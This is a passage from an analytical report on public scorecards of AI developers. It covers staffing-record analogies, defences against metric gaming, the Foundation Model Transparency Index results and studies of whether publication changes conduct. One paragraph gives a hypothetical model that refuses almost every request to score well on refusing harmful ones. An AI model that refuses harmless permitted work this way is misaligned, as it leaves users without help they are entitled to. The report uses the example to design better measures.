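- **Access.** OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave evaluators at most three weeks of continuous access. Neither they nor Meta reported letting evaluators retrain the model or examine its internal workings directly.
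- **Test questions.** A developer that keeps an evaluator's questions could train its next model on them. Google DeepMind says it doesn't log them, and OpenAI offers the same on request when it is technically feasible.

### Nursing homes and their payrolls

US nursing homes show how much a figure can change when a record that is harder to game replaces a self-report. The federal government gives each home a star rating, based partly on how many nurses and aides it has per resident. Until 2018 the homes reported these numbers themselves, and only for the two weeks before an inspection. A home that could guess when inspectors were coming could bring in extra staff.

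In April 2018 the ratings switched to payroll records, which homes had been required to submit since 2016. Kaiser Health News found that summer that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12%. Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski studied a year of daily payroll data in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (2019). Registered nurses spent an average of 17 fewer minutes per resident per day at weekends than on weekdays. Staffing also rose around inspections and fell afterwards.

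The two methods cover different periods and count hours slightly differently, so the 12% doesn't measure lying. Payroll records can't show whether staff did their jobs well, but they are harder to falsify because a home uses them to pay people.

AI developers have similar records. Cloud computing bills and usage logs could show how much computing power a safety team actually used, and an outside tester's access log could show when testing began. Developers are unlikely to hand these to a public database, but an auditor or regulator could check them and publish one figure. Compilers could then use that figure instead of the company's estimate.

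### Design defences and their costs

Better evidence makes lying harder, but a company can also raise its score with true statements, for example by writing a policy to fit a criterion. Preventing this depends on how the database's compilers design its measures. David Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) discusses several defences, including combined, random and secret measures. It also recommends working out how people might exploit a measure before introducing it.

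One defence is to use several measures that constrain each other. Gasser and his co-authors, in Issues in Science and Technology, give the example of hiring software, which can have separate measures for choosing suitable candidates, treating groups equally and working across different sets of applicants. For an AI model, a compiler could pair the share of harmful requests it refuses with the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refused almost everything would do well on the first and badly on the second. Compilers can choose the second measure by asking what the easiest way of raising the first would damage. Using several measures makes extra work for everyone, and readers no longer get a simple answer when the measures disagree.

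Compilers can also keep their criteria secret or change them each year, so that companies can't prepare for particular items. Secrecy is a serious drawback in a public record, because readers can't check the scores and a company that hears about the criteria informally gains an unfair advantage. It is better to publish a large pool of indicators and randomly choose which ones to score after the deadline for evidence, so that developers have to take the whole pool seriously.

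The random draw adds noise, however. Suppose the pool has 60 indicators, a developer meets half of them, and compilers draw 20 each year. The standard deviation of its score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20 × 40 ÷ 59) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points

An organisation's score would typically move by about 10 points from one year to the next even if nothing about the organisation changed. Compilers could reduce this movement by scoring a fixed core of measures every year and choosing only the rest at random.

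Compilers who can't check every claim thoroughly can audit a random sample instead. If 5 of a developer's 100 claims are false, an audit of 20 random claims has a 68% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one is false, the chance is 20%.

Audits also need to carry a penalty for false claims. If one claim in five is audited, a developer keeps the point for a false claim 80% of the time. If it lost that point and four more whenever it was caught, it would break even on average, so the extra penalty has to be more than four points. That would be harsh on a company that made an honest mistake, so compilers should hear its explanation first. Getting the evidence is a larger obstacle, because a public database can demand supporting documents for the claims it audits but can't make a developer supply them.

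Indicators can also have expiry dates. Gasser and his co-authors want a sunset clause in every major evaluation framework, so that a test lapses unless someone shows that it still works. Some AI tests are already nearly obsolete. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the hacking challenges in a benchmark called Cybench, and Anthropic says the latest models have nearly exhausted tests of this kind. In the transparency index, all 13 companies earn the points for publishing their terms of use and a log of model changes.

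An indicator that every developer passes doesn't distinguish between them, but dropping it may encourage them to stop doing what it records. Compilers can instead remove it from the score and keep recording it. They should be more reluctant to retire an indicator that every developer fails, because readers should know about the failure. For example, no company in the transparency index discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests.

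The last defence is to check regularly whether a measure still predicts the outcome it is supposed to. Gasser and his co-authors think regulators, auditors or standards bodies should do this permanently. For example, the compiler of a database might predict that developers with higher scores for internal monitoring will find more of their own incidents before outsiders do, and check a year later whether they did.

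With nine developers, though, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a useful measure could easily fail the test. Comparing individual model releases would give more data, although releases from the same developer aren't independent. Compilers should write down in advance what they predict and which outcome they will measure, because with so few cases it is easy to find a pattern afterwards.

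### Revising indicators or keeping them

Several of these defences require changing the indicators, which makes it harder to see whether companies are improving. The two best-known scorecards have made opposite choices about this trade-off.

For the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 old ones and left 9 unchanged. They set stricter standards and covered newer practices such as training on AI-generated data. They also made some requests more realistic, such as asking for a company's five largest data sources instead of all of them.

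But the researchers also conclude that transparency has deteriorated since 2024, which is hard to establish with so few unchanged indicators. Harder questions could have lowered the scores even if companies disclosed as much as before. Meta lost 29 points and Amazon only 2, so the new questions probably don't explain all of the decline. Mistral lost 37, but it had also stopped writing its own report.

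The underlying facts are easier to compare than the scores. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it didn't. That is a step backwards whatever the scoring rules, but a reader who saw only the company's third place in 2025 would not have known about it.

The Future of Life Institute kept nearly all its indicators so that readers could follow each company over time. This also tells developers what to improve, which is good if they improve it, but they may instead learn which points are easy to earn. Indicators that take a lot of work to satisfy seem safer. One that the institute kept was human uplift trials, which test whether people can do more harm with a model than without it. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for 4.7, and none of the nine developers in the 2026 index reported one for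 its flagship model. Developers knew about the indicator and still hadn't found an easy way to satisfy it.

Compilers could therefore keep the indicators that are hard to fake and replace the easy ones more often. When they make a large change, they can score one edition under both the old and new rules. For the transparency index, that would have meant about 1,180 decisions beyond the usual 1,300, so double scoring is realistic only for occasional revisions. A database that stores the original facts can instead apply the new rules to old entries wherever it has the information, which takes less work.

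### Keeping the record going

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote AI Lab Watch, stopped updating it in September 2025. He also ran AISafetyClaims.org, which he last updated two weeks earlier. A record that depends on one person can end whenever they get tired, run out of money or find more useful work.

When a database is no longer updated, projects that rely on it have to collect the missing information themselves. The Future of Life Institute used AI Lab Watch's list of developers' safety research, but had to add the newer research itself for the 2026 index. Anyone starting a database should decide early who could take it over, let others copy the data, and show the date of the last check on every page.

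The work is also slow. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year, including the first four months to design and review indicators and about two months for companies' replies. Scoring every item twice took 2,600 judgements. At ten minutes each, that would be about 430 hours, or 11 weeks of full-time work for one person, not counting disputes with companies.

AI agents can do some of this work. The transparency researchers' agent was best at finding scattered information about how companies distribute and monitor their models. For each company, it found information the human team had missed on 3 to 14 indicators in this area. It helped much less with training data and computing power, where it added at most one item per company and missed up to eight. The researchers think this is because those answers require careful reading of a few long documents.

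Sometimes only an expert could tell which of the agent's findings were relevant. The agent ran on Claude 4, and newer models would probably need less checking, except on entries that could damage a company's reputation.

Using an AI model also creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic makes Claude, and the agent gathered evidence on Anthropic and five other companies. Nothing suggests that it favoured Anthropic, and people reviewed everything it found, but running a second company's model on the same task would be a sensible check. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, also helped to write the EU's code of practice, and the index compares companies that signed the code with those that didn't. The paper discloses this in a footnote, but a database should put such information where readers will see it.

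Every source of funding has a drawback. Money from developers creates the same ties that make outside evaluators less independent. Subscriptions from investors give the publisher a reason to put the best data behind a paywall. Donors may have strong views about AI, and government money can end after an election. A publisher can at least answer the same three questions about its own funders that the Future of Life Institute asks about evaluators.

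Even careful publishers make mistakes. The institute's summary states that OpenAI is the only company to disclose whether outside testing came before or after broad internal use, but the appendix includes Meta's answer that the tests came first. A public corrections page should list each correction and any score that changed. Compilers should also tell anyone they know has reused the data, because errors in a scorecard quickly spread to news stories and other databases.

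Companies may also sue, or threaten to. Defamation law varies by country, but in England a publisher that is sued generally has to prove that what it wrote was true, or show that it was honest opinion or in the public interest. A small non-profit could run out of money before it won. Saving sources, offering a right of reply and separating facts from opinions all reduce the risk. Compilers should budget for a lawyer and insurance from the start, since they may otherwise have to delete accurate entries they can't afford to defend.

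## Whether publishing the records changes conduct

A database that needs months of checking, a lawyer and insurance is easier to justify if it makes developers more careful as well as informing readers. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly in the hope that making safety practices visible and comparable will put companies' reputations at stake and so offset the commercial pressure to cut corners.

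For that to work, several things have to happen in turn, and each would leave its own evidence.

1. People who matter to the developer see the record. Buyers would cite it in tenders, or applicants would bring it up in interviews.
2. They act differently because of it. Some would choose another supplier or employer, and researchers would have to show that they wouldn't have done so anyway.
3. The developer responds. Dated documents or staff accounts would link a decision to the record.
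4. The response makes its work safer. Outside tests would find fewer dangerous failures, or the developer would catch more problems before release.

Most of the evidence on AI developers concerns what they publish, because that is easiest to observe. There is much less evidence on whether anyone made them publish it, or whether publishing it made their models safer.

### Three years of the transparency index

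The transparency index, which scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, is the longest series available. Its average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Both the rise and the fall are partly due to the index's method.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same 100 indicators and scoring standards, but the researchers asked companies to write reports instead of searching for public information. Companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added an average of 14.2 points to their scores. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 44, so new information accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise. The rest could come from old information that the researchers had missed, newer models, or the different set of companies.

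The index increased disclosure, mostly because someone asked companies for the information. AI21 Labs published its first model card for the model assessed, and Writer revealed the carbon emissions from training its model. But disclosure can improve without any change in conduct. The largest group of new answers concerned the people who label training data. Many of these came from companies explaining that they used no outside workers, which is useful to know but didn't improve any worker's pay.

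In 2024, companies that had also been graded in 2023 scored only about one point higher than newcomers. The gap should have been much larger if the 2023 grades had led companies to change. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the newcomers could have read the first edition and prepared for the second.

The fall in 2025 shrinks considerably when the same companies are compared. The averages below use the published scores.

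| Companies compared | Years | Earlier average | Later average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored (14, then 13) | 2024 and 2025 | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 2024 and 2025 | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 2024 and 2025 | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| The six scored in every edition | 2023 and 2025 | 35.8 | 43.0 | +7.2 |

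About 11 points of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies were scored. The five companies that dropped out had averaged about 63, while the four that joined averaged 21.5. The rest of the fall is hard to interpret because of the new indicators.

The average score of the seven companies that kept writing reports barely changed, but their individual scores spread further apart. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while OpenAI fell from 49 to 35 and Meta from 60 to 31. Looking only at these seven may also make the industry seem more transparent than it is, since companies that stop writing reports may have become more secretive.

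Meta is the clearest case of a real retreat, because it wrote its own report both times. According to Stanford HAI, it released no technical report for Llama 4. Meta had published a list of restricted behaviours for Llama 2, but Wan and colleagues found no equivalent for Llama 4. Meta ranked first in 2023, so a good ranking evidently wasn't enough to keep it transparent.

Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret. Mistral no longer wrote its own report, and the model assessed had changed from the downloadable Mistral 7B to the closed Medium 3. Mistral did disclose less about its flagship, but the reason may have been a new business strategy unrelated to the index.

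### Why five large developers score alike

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. In 2025 they ranked in the middle of the table, with scores between 31 and 46, and DeepSeek was the only other company ranked among them. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If that is right, a ranking can improve the worst large companies but won't do much for the others.

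Earlier scores fit this explanation fairly well. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five was 42 points in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Amazon, which started with the lowest score, 12, rose to 41 in a year.

The companies could also have ended up with similar scores even if they ignored their rank. They face similar risks from copyright lawsuits, which discourage them from describing their training data, and they can all afford staff to write usage policies. We would then expect them to score worse than the other companies on what goes into a model and better on what happens after release. As a group, they do score considerably worse on the first and slightly better on the second.

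Some of the similarity is also superficial. Amazon and Google scored two points apart but got different results on 18 of the 100 indicators, and Meta matches each of the other four companies on fewer than 70. The forum could in theory have coordinated its members' answers, but the researchers know of no evidence that it did.

The draft scores could help to settle whether companies care mainly about avoiding the bottom of the ranking. If they do, those with the lowest draft scores should add the most information before publication, and those in the middle should add little. But each company sees only its own draft score, so it would have to guess its rank.

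### Who pays attention to the grades

Some evidence suggests that business customers influence how much developers disclose. Several developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the 2024 index because customers wanted to understand how transparent their products were. In 2025 the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored an average of 68, compared with 29 for the other nine. But business customers could ask questions without having seen a scorecard, and some developers said they tell customers more than they tell the public.

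World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) describes a coalition of investors that began directly pressing 44 technology companies in September 2022 to publish ethical principles for AI. Within about a year and a half, 19 had done so, and some companies said privately that the pressure had led them to publish or to do so sooner. But ChatGPT came out two months after the campaign started, so many of them might have published principles anyway.

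AI principles are also easy to publish. As they became more common across the industry, the share that mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%. The coalition has had less success with the biggest companies. By November 2025, Microsoft was the only one of the five largest actively engaging with it.

Lawmakers may be a more important audience, because a law can bind companies that ignore rankings. Wan and colleagues say that the EU's transparency rules for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress both drew on the 2023 index. They are describing the influence of their own work, but the claim is plausible.

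There seems to be no published study of whether the grades given to AI developers affect where people apply for jobs. This is a significant gap because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers.

The companies have said little in public. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that taking part showed companies cared, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) also presented the five companies' responses to the previous survey as a win for transparency. But the number of participants did not grow in the next survey, which five of nine companies answered, compared with five of eight before.

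Interviews could better show whether publishing the records changes conduct. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kogen of a ranking of 26 technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. She read the publisher's internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had clear influence. Nobody appears to have done a similar study of an AI scorecard. Company staff might exaggerate a scorecard's influence to please the researchers, but they could at least describe a meeting where a grade changed a decision.

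### Campaigns and legal deadlines

Whistleblowing policies are one case where the steps can be traced. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that, of the companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full policy, and that OpenAI had done so after unfavourable press coverage. That month the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, began campaigning for the others to publish theirs. Its open letter, *Call on AI Companies*, cited the institute's findings.

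In December Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework, but not other misconduct. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal.

The part about regulators is doubtful. California's SB 53, which includes protections for whistleblowers, was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that the EU's code of practice gives publishing a whistleblowing policy as an example of a healthy risk culture. But the law can't be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral still hadn't published full policies. The scorecard, the campaign and the new rules may all have contributed, and Anthropic may have been more willing than the others to begin with. The Information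 reported that one company, which it didn't name, responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

Legal deadlines have had more visible effects. Anthropic published *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) on 19 December, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) said Anthropic was the first major developer to give such details. By the following summer, as US and EU deadlines approached, the Future of Life Institute found that five developers had fuller safety frameworks.

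The content of the changes, like their timing, suggests that the law prompted them. Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework, and Wan and colleagues note that this matches a risk named in the EU code. A grade is unlikely to have prompted that addition.

Even with the law in place, the institute found that some frameworks still lack measurable thresholds and independent audits. Mistral, which is based in the EU and signed the code, still hadn't published a framework by June 2026, two months before EU regulators could start imposing fines. One company is weak evidence, but Mistral's delay may mean that a deadline works best when a penalty comes with it.

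The transparency index could test the law's effect more directly. The EU now requires a public summary of each model's training data, and the index's 2025 indicators follow the official template for it. If companies start to disclose more about training data but no more about other subjects, the law will be the most likely reason.

### What stronger studies have found

The best evidence that a public record can improve an AI product comes from software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three companies' systems, which did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added two companies that the first study had not named.

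| Company | Named in the first study? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 35% | 17% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| Megvii | Yes | 35% | 4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 23% |

The two extra companies make this much more convincing than a before-and-after comparison alone. If the whole industry had been improving at the same rate, they should have done better too. But five companies are still very few, and the ones named were not chosen at random.

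Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, studied several hundred companies using environmental ratings from KLD, a firm that advised socially responsible investors. KLD expanded its coverage from about 650 US companies to about 3,000 between 2001 and 2003, so many companies were rated for the first time regardless of their own conduct.

The researchers then compared toxic emissions, which US plants must report to the federal government. Companies with poor first ratings later improved more than companies with better ratings or none. The comparison with unrated companies matters because unusually dirty companies often become cleaner even without a rating. The response to a poor rating was stronger where improvement was cheap or regulation was already strict.

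In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied press releases about workplace safety violations. From 2009, the US safety regulator generally issued one when the penalty exceeded a cutoff, usually around $40,000. Workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff were probably much alike apart from the publicity, so Johnson compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces near each group.

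After a press release, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Johnson calculated that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. The evidence suggested that employers mainly worried about how their workers would react. Injuries also fell, so employers had improved more than their paperwork.

Hospital report cards had a much worse result. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. New York's figures looked excellent. Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the adjusted death rate had fallen by 41% in three years.

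Those figures covered only people who had the operation. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used records for elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare the two states with the rest of the country. They looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack, operated on or not, because hospitals have little control over who has a heart attack. They judged how ill patients had been beforehand by their hospital care in the previous year.

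Bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier as a group on this measure, which suggests that surgeons were avoiding the sickest. One benefit was that very ill patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to them, but overall, costs rose and sicker patients did worse. The paper concludes that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

AI developers can also choose what they are judged on. Companies that write reports for the transparency index choose which of their models to submit, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a company could submit its most transparent one. A database that covers every major model, including those a developer uses only internally, would make this kind of selection harder.

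### When exposure makes companies say less

A company that fears criticism can also respond by disclosing less. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, modelled a company that can publish its good environmental results and hide its bad ones, while campaigners look for what it has hidden. In their model, punishing selective disclosure makes the company disclose less under some conditions.

A higher chance of being caught can lead a company to publish nothing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company gains 3 by publishing a good result and loses 10 if campaigners catch it hiding a bad one. If they catch it 20% of the time, publishing only the good result gains it 3 − 2 = 1 on average. If they catch it 40% of the time, it loses 1 on average, so it does better to publish nothing. Publishing both results would also avoid the penalty, but the company won't do that if the bad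 result is embarrassing enough.

Real companies sometimes behave like this. Carlos and Lewis (2018) found in *Strategic Silence* that some members of a well-known sustainability index didn't publicise their membership. Companies were more likely to keep quiet when publicising it could have made them look hypocritical.

The evidence from AI is only suggestive. The number of companies writing reports for the transparency index fell from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025, but fear of a bad grade doesn't explain this well, because the five companies that left the index had scored above average. Of those that declined to take part in 2025, one said it wasn't an AI developer and another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company selling to businesses. These could be excuses, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

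Publishers can at least avoid rewarding silence by criticising a refusal to answer as prominently as a bad result.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

The successful cases had several things in common that the hospital report cards partly lacked.

| What helped | Evidence | Among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure was hard to improve without improving the thing itself | Face software got better, while surgeons could choose healthier patients | True of outside tests with new questions, but not of most policies |
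| Someone with power over the organisation cared | Employers feared their workers' reaction | Staff and business customers have power, but there is little sign that they use the grades |
| Improvement was affordable | Polluters with cheap options improved more | True of fixing a known flaw, but not of delaying a major release |
| The organisation couldn't opt out | The safety regulator needed nobody's permission | Publishers can grade a company that refuses to help, but it still controls much of the evidence |

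On this evidence, publication should change conduct most when the fault is specific, outsiders can measure it and developers can fix it, such as a safeguard that fails against a known attack. It is least likely to change conduct when acting better would mean losing a lead over competitors. All four developers that weakened their pledges to pause did so despite the prospect of a bad grade, even though the institute was grading their competitors too.

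Staff may be the most promising audience. Experienced AI researchers are hard to replace and can often move to a competitor, so they probably have more influence over their employers than the workers in Johnson's study did. To use that influence, a publisher could send job applicants a short list of questions based on each developer's record, then ask them later whether the list had affected their choice of employer.

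### A test with staggered dates

Publishers could test whether grades change conduct by releasing them for different companies at different times. Normally all the grades come out on the same day, which leaves no companies without published grades to use as a comparison. Staggering the releases would make the comparison fairer, and it would take six months.

1. Grade 24 developers and send each its own results privately, so that all of them get the same feedback.
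2. Pair developers of similar size and country, and draw lots to decide which one in each pair has its grade published immediately.
3. Publish the other 12 grades after six months.
4. Just before that, have outsiders who don't know which grades are public repeat the same measurements on all 24.

The measurements should include some that a developer can't improve by writing a document. Testers could attack each model's safeguards with new questions, or report a flaw and count the days until the developer fixes it. Both groups of developers would face the same legal deadlines and news, so neither the deadlines nor the news could easily explain a difference between the groups.

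The main problem is the small number of developers. With 12 in each group, and ignoring the small gain from pairing, the smallest effect that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting is about:

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.1 standard deviations

That is a large effect. If the first measurements correlate with the later ones at 0.7, adjusting for them lowers the smallest detectable effect to about 0.8. Stanford's researchers contacted only 23 companies in 2025, so finding many more than 24 would be difficult. Such a study could detect a change as large as the one in face software, but it would probably miss a modest improvement.

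The waiting companies might also improve because they know their turn is coming or have seen what happened to a competitor. Johnson's neighbouring workplaces reacted this way. The two groups would then look too similar, and the study would understate the effect of publication. Publishers would also need an exception for urgent dangers, since nobody should hide a serious flaw from the people it threatens for the sake of an experiment.

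A second version would randomise indicators instead of companies, which would give more data from fewer companies. With nine developers and 30 indicators, the publisher would have 270 results, and it could release a random half of each developer's results now and the rest later. If the published results improved more than the hidden ones, publicity would be the likely cause. Developers must not know which results will be published next, and the publisher should check whether the hidden results got worse. If they did, the developer probably just moved effort from them to the published ones.
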